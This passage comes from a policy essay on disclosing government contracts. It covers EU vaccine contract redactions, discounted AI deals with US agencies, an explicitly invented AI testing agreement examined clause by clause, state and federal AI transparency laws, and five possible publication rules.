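| Prices and advance payments | Yes | Rivals and other buyers could work out a company's pricing strategy |
| Delivery schedules | Yes | They would reveal a company's capacity |
| What a company owes for late or missing deliveries | Yes | It would show how much financial risk the company had accepted |
| Production sites and subcontractors | Yes | They were part of the company's industrial strategy |
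| Compensation that governments would pay a company if its vaccine harmed people (indemnification) | No | The Commission had not shown a real risk to the company |
| Rules on donating and reselling doses | No | The Commission's decision had given no specific reason |
| Some definitions, including "best reasonable efforts" | No | The Commission had not explained the harm |

The Commission had argued that people who knew the exact indemnification terms would bring unjustified claims against the companies. The court replied that anyone harmed by a defective vaccine could sue the manufacturer regardless of the contract, and that the clause only determined who would ultimately pay. The Commission also feared that competitors would use gaps in a company's cover in their advertising, but every supplier had a broadly similar clause.

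The Commission appealed. In June 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, recommended rejecting the Commission's arguments on the clauses he examined. Rantos (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*, noted that the Commission had based its warning of mass litigation mainly on the fact that more than 70% of Europeans had received a dose. The opinion does not bind the judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Commission did not grant the public sufficiently broad access to agreements*, 2026), and they do not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

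In a parallel case, lawyers representing 86,000 petitioners successfully challenged the Commission's decision to release the negotiators' conflict-of-interest declarations without their names. Rantos agreed with the General Court that nobody could properly check an anonymous declaration. The public might suspect officials who negotiate with AI developers of hoping for a job at one of the companies, and it couldn't properly check their declarations either if they were anonymous.

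The Commission was pleased that the General Court had followed it on most points, and it could reasonably claim to have won on prices. But according to Euronews (2024), it also said that the contracts' legal requirements meant disclosure could have led to damages claims at taxpayers' expense. The Commission had accepted this risk by signing the contracts. A government that intends to publish a contract can avoid the risk by refusing to promise secrecy for terms that don't need it.

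The rulings on delivery are harder to accept from the public's point of view. The dispute with AstraZeneca was about what the company had to deliver and when, which is the kind of term the court let the Commission hide. By 2022 the Commission had blacked out the schedules in seven of the 13 documents it released, though AstraZeneca's was not among them. The court judged the Commission's decision as of February 2022, when most of the contracts were still running and companies were negotiating with other buyers. It disregarded later statements by AstraZeneca and CureVac that, according to the members of parliament, showed that disclosure did them no harm. The same redactions might be much harder to defend now.

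### Dollar offers of AI to US agencies

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google followed at 47 cents, and in September xAI offered its Grok models at 42 cents for 18 months.

Announcing these prices had a very different effect from the one in Denmark. Each company could see what the others had charged, and it matched or undercut them. The fee was too small to matter to any of them, and they presumably wanted officials to get used to their products. The offers also show that companies will sometimes let a discount be made public, even though other governments could then ask OpenAI for a $1 deal.

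The danger that companies will coordinate their prices begins when the introductory offers end. On the announced terms, OpenAI's first year ended in August 2026 and xAI's offer lasts until March 2027. President Trump's order of February 2026 interrupted Anthropic's offer. After a year with one chatbot, an agency has to negotiate a realistic price with a company that knows how inconvenient it would be to switch. If the government published each company's discount per user soon after every renewal, OpenAI and Google could each check whether the other was cutting its prices.

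The federal government could get much of the benefit of open prices without that risk. GSA can show every federal agency what the others paid, so agencies can compare offers without publication. States, cities and foreign governments couldn't make that comparison, however, because they have no access to GSA's files. Voters would also know less about the cost. Publishing the prices later would help them, but the Danish figures suggest that a three-month delay is too short.

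These arguments apply to the price but hardly at all to the other terms. Taxpayers learn very little from a price of $1 and would learn more from the rules for renewal, the limits on what the company may do with an agency's data, and any help it must give an agency that wants to switch to a competitor. Except for a renewal price, none of these would help companies much in keeping prices high. A clause on who pays when a model's mistake injures somebody resembles the vaccine indemnities, so an American company would also have trouble explaining how publishing the clause caused commercial harm, though a US court would apply its own trade secret rules.

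There are reasons both to publish and to withhold promises about performance, such as how quickly the company must restore a failed service. Publishing them might reveal something about a supplier's capacity, as the vaccine schedules did. But if they were secret and an AI service failed during an emergency, the public couldn't check a company's claim that it had promised only its best efforts. Europeans were in that position in January 2021.

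A $1 contract would probably be exempt from rules that require disclosure only above a certain value, but Slovakia's register would include it.

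## Which clauses could be published: a worked example and possible rules

Under a rule like Slovakia's, officials would decide clause by clause which details of an AI testing agreement to withhold. The ten clauses below are from an imaginary agreement between CAISI and a developer. The terms are invented because the real ones are secret, but several resemble arrangements that NIST or the companies have described.

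### An imaginary testing agreement

| Clause | Who gains from reading it | What harm disclosure could do | Publication that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties: CAISI, the developer, and a list of other agencies that may see results | Voters and Congress, who could check whether a White House office is on the list | Spies could target any testers it names | Full, with job titles instead of testers' names |
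| 2. Models covered: any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, plus a schedule of the next two models and their launch dates | Smaller developers, and customers checking whether a product was covered | Rivals could plan their own launches around the schedule | Full for the definition, delayed until launch for the schedule |
| 3. Notice: CAISI gets each model 30 days before release and hears of later changes | Customers, journalists and foreign testers | Very little | Full |
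| 4. Safeguards: CAISI gets the public version and one without safeguards, through a connection that the clause describes | Researchers judging how thorough the tests were | A description of the connection could help a thief | Redacted |
| 5. Security of the test site: its address, equipment and entry procedures | Almost nobody outside the two parties | It would help someone planning to steal the model | None |
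| 6. Bad results: the developer must answer CAISI in writing before release, but may release the model anyway | Anyone who relies on the claim that the government tested a model | Other governments might ask for the same promise | Full |
| 7. Findings: CAISI may publish a summary 60 days after release, and the developer may ask it to cut details useful to attackers | Researchers, customers and competitors | Very little, though a particular finding might have to wait | Full |
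| 8. Payment: none, but the developer provides free computing time | Taxpayers, and rivals who suspect a favour | Very little, unless the government is buying something at a discount | Full |
| 9. Liability: the government pays up to $20 million if its staff leak a model | Taxpayers | The figure might hint at how the developer values its model | Full |
| 10. Exit: either side may leave after 30 days' notice, and CAISI then deletes its copies | Congress and the public | Leaving might look bad for the developer | Full, including any notice to leave |

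A developer would have most reason to object to publishing clause 6. Its lawyers might offer CAISI less if European regulators could read the promise of a written answer and ask for one too. That is a drawback, but readers who can't see the clause may assume that a tested model has been approved.

The promise in clause 4 could be published, though a security official might reasonably want to withhold the whole clause. NIST has already announced that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, so a thief would learn little from the promise. The description of the connection could be more useful to a thief, so a careful drafter would move it to clause 5. The drafter should also keep anything the public needs to know out of clause 5, such as a duty to tell Congress if someone steals a model.

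Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined, as the Pentagon argued about Project Maven. If CAISI announced the day it received each model, a rival who had read clause 3 could add 30 days and guess the launch date fairly well. CAISI could easily avoid this by waiting until after the launch to announce the day it received the model.

### How California and New York treat redactions

California already has a rule for redacting a sensitive AI document before publication. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

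*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets two conditions on redaction. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. If the same rule had applied to OpenAI's Pentagon contract, the blacked-out section on "System Oversight" would have come with an explanation, and readers could have told whether the government was protecting the design of a filter or only the name of an office.

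The weakness of the Californian rule is that the developer judges its own redactions. Nobody routinely receives the unredacted original, so an official would need a reason to be suspicious before asking for it. Keeping the original still matters, because a company has a reason not to invent a justification for a redaction if it knows investigators might one day compare the two versions.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Developers would have had to keep the unredacted original for as long as they offered the model, plus five years, and show it to the attorney general on request. The governor then negotiated changes, which were signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that these changes brought the Act closer to California's law, and the final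 rule on redactions appears to be much the same as California's. New York will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act, which takes effect in January 2027. An office with its own staff may be more likely to question a weak justification for a redaction than a prosecutor with many other cases.

Both laws cover companies' own documents, not their agreements with governments. A developer in California must tell the public how it manages the risk that its model could help someone build a weapon, but not what it promised CAISI.

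### The federal bills

No federal bill appears to require that testing agreements be published either, though Congress had several frontier AI proposals before it in December 2026.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, copies and strengthens California's rule on redactions. A developer would have to send the unredacted document to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could also set standards for justifying redactions. The bill seems inconsistent on audits, because another provision would give the same official only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

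The bill's transparency section requires developers to publish safety frameworks, audit reports and a report on each new model, and requires the Under Secretary to publish a list of large developers. It does not mention agreements with the government. Developers must report on a model once they deploy it, but the bill does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, so giving CAISI a model to test would not trigger a report. The report due at deployment would have to describe how far the developer used a third party to assess the model, so readers might learn that CAISI had tested it but not on what terms.

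LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two more proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison mentions no duty to publish agreements. Neither does the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which promises "increased transparency from frontier labs". Both descriptions are short, though, and could easily have omitted a minor clause.

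These bills might still make much of the example public in another way. If Congress made testing compulsory, the notice period and the consequences of a bad result would probably be set out in a statute or regulation, which anyone can read. The FRONTIER Act would require its regulations to go through the usual public notice and comment. The companies would then have less to negotiate in private, although agreements on practical matters such as clauses 4 and 5 would remain.

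A bill that kept testing voluntary would leave more to negotiation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a voluntary federal programme for testing models in the Great American AI Act, another discussion draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the bill would also establish CAISI in law, so it would be a natural place for a duty to publish the centre's agreements. The SAFE AI Act might be another, since Representative Don Beyer said in November that its sponsors were still seeking input on the text.

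### Five possible publication rules

**Default publication with listed exceptions.** This is the Center for Global Development's approach, and it would release most of the example. The list is its weak point, because an official who wants to hide a clause can nearly always find a reason, as the White House did for every page of its framework records. A short list would be harder to abuse than a general exception for commercial confidentiality. For a testing agreement, it might cover the names of testers, the site and means of access, unreleased models and unfixed vulnerabilities. A developer could fairly object that nobody can foresee every legitimate secret, but it could publicly ask for a new exception.

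One possible rule is to use a standard public template with a short private schedule. NIST has already published a template for its research consortium, so it knows how to write one. Developers would all sign the same template, which would reduce the worry that they will compare terms and all ask for the easiest.

But common terms may have to suit the least willing developer. If one company would accept 60 days' notice and another only 14, the template might require only 14. CAISI could treat the template as a minimum and publish any extra promises separately, although developers may see little reason to make them.

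The parties might also move important terms into the schedule, much as a secret version of Google's terms of service apparently replaced the public one in the Nimbus contract. The template would need to limit the schedule to a few subjects and state that the published text prevails if the two conflict.

**Agreements could be filed confidentially with legislators or an auditor.** California does something similar with reports of serious AI accidents. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must report them to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

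Filing would suit clause 5, which someone independent should read even though the public should not. It would work much less well as a rule for the whole agreement. Legislators who found a bad term might be unable to tell anyone, and the record of the Case-Zablocki Act suggests that their staff might not have time to look for one. Filing would also not help a smaller developer find out what its rivals were offered.

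An auditor would have more time. The Federation of American Scientists proposed research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors of the classified AI tests. These centres could also read the private schedules and publish a sentence confirming that each contains only what the rule allows. They don't depend on AI companies for money, because agreements with their government sponsors restrict their outside work. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be a poor choice for checking a Pentagon contract. The Government Accountability Office would be a better choice because it works for Congress.

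**Fixed release dates.** If a release date is set in advance, officials don't have to decide when information no longer needs to be secret, and they can't put off the decision. The right delay is hard to choose. Five years, the period that protects companies' proposals for Pentagon prototypes, would be useless for AI because nobody will be using the model by then. A three-month delay was too short to stop Danish concrete firms from matching each other's prices.

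It may be better to tie release to an event. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone its public report until the first ordinary deployment, as long as it gave the report to the Under Secretary at the time. The schedule in clause 2 could work the same way, with each entry becoming public when the model launches. But a model built only for the armed forces may never have an ordinary deployment, and a developer may cancel a model before launch, so the rule also needs a final date, perhaps a year or two after signing, with a new written reason for any extension.

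**A register could list every signed version of an agreement.** To prevent a repeat of the confusion over OpenAI's P00003 contract, each entry could give the date, the signatories, the version it replaces and a list of anything withheld. It could also include a digital fingerprint of the complete document, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single letter. When the government released the full text, readers could recalculate the fingerprint to check that it was the same document.

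The public would learn little from a register without the text of the agreements, so it works best alongside another rule. It also depends on officials to fill it in and then leave it alone, and they did not leave CAISI's May 2026 announcement alone. Requiring the company to list the agreement on its own website would help, because an agreement missing from one of the two lists would be easy to spot.

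### Terms that nobody writes down

All five rules apply only to documents, so a company that disliked them could agree to the same things by telephone. The administration's dealings with AI companies already rely partly on informal pressure. One example is the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also sees as a step towards licensing. The controls were not a term of any agreement, so no rule for publishing agreements would have revealed that pressure.

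Companies do have their own reasons to put some terms in writing. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards will want a signed promise that CAISI will keep it secure, delete it afterwards and pay for any leak. These clauses protect the company, but it has no similar reason to write down clause 6. A publication rule could therefore produce agreements that carefully protect the developer and don't mention what happens after a bad result.

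The law could prevent some of this by requiring the parties to address certain subjects in every agreement, even if they only write "none". A developer with no duty to respond to CAISI's findings would then have to acknowledge that in the agreement. The parties could still reach an oral understanding that contradicted the text, but an official would then have to sign a false public record, and many would refuse. Congress could also define an agreement broadly enough to include emails that set terms, much as it extended the Case-Zablocki Act to non-binding documents.

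Finding the right penalty is harder. Denying legal force to unpublished agreements, as Slovakia does, would not worry a developer that gives CAISI free access to its models. Forbidding CAISI to accept a model without a published agreement would mainly hurt CAISI and could delay the testing of a dangerous model.

A better penalty might be to take away the right to tell customers about the testing, which developers want. Every CAISI agreement could let the company advertise government testing only while the full text, apart from the listed exceptions, is public. This would cost the government nothing and would give the company's marketing department a reason to argue for publication. It would not affect a developer that would rather not mention the tests, and while testing is voluntary, that developer can also refuse to take part.
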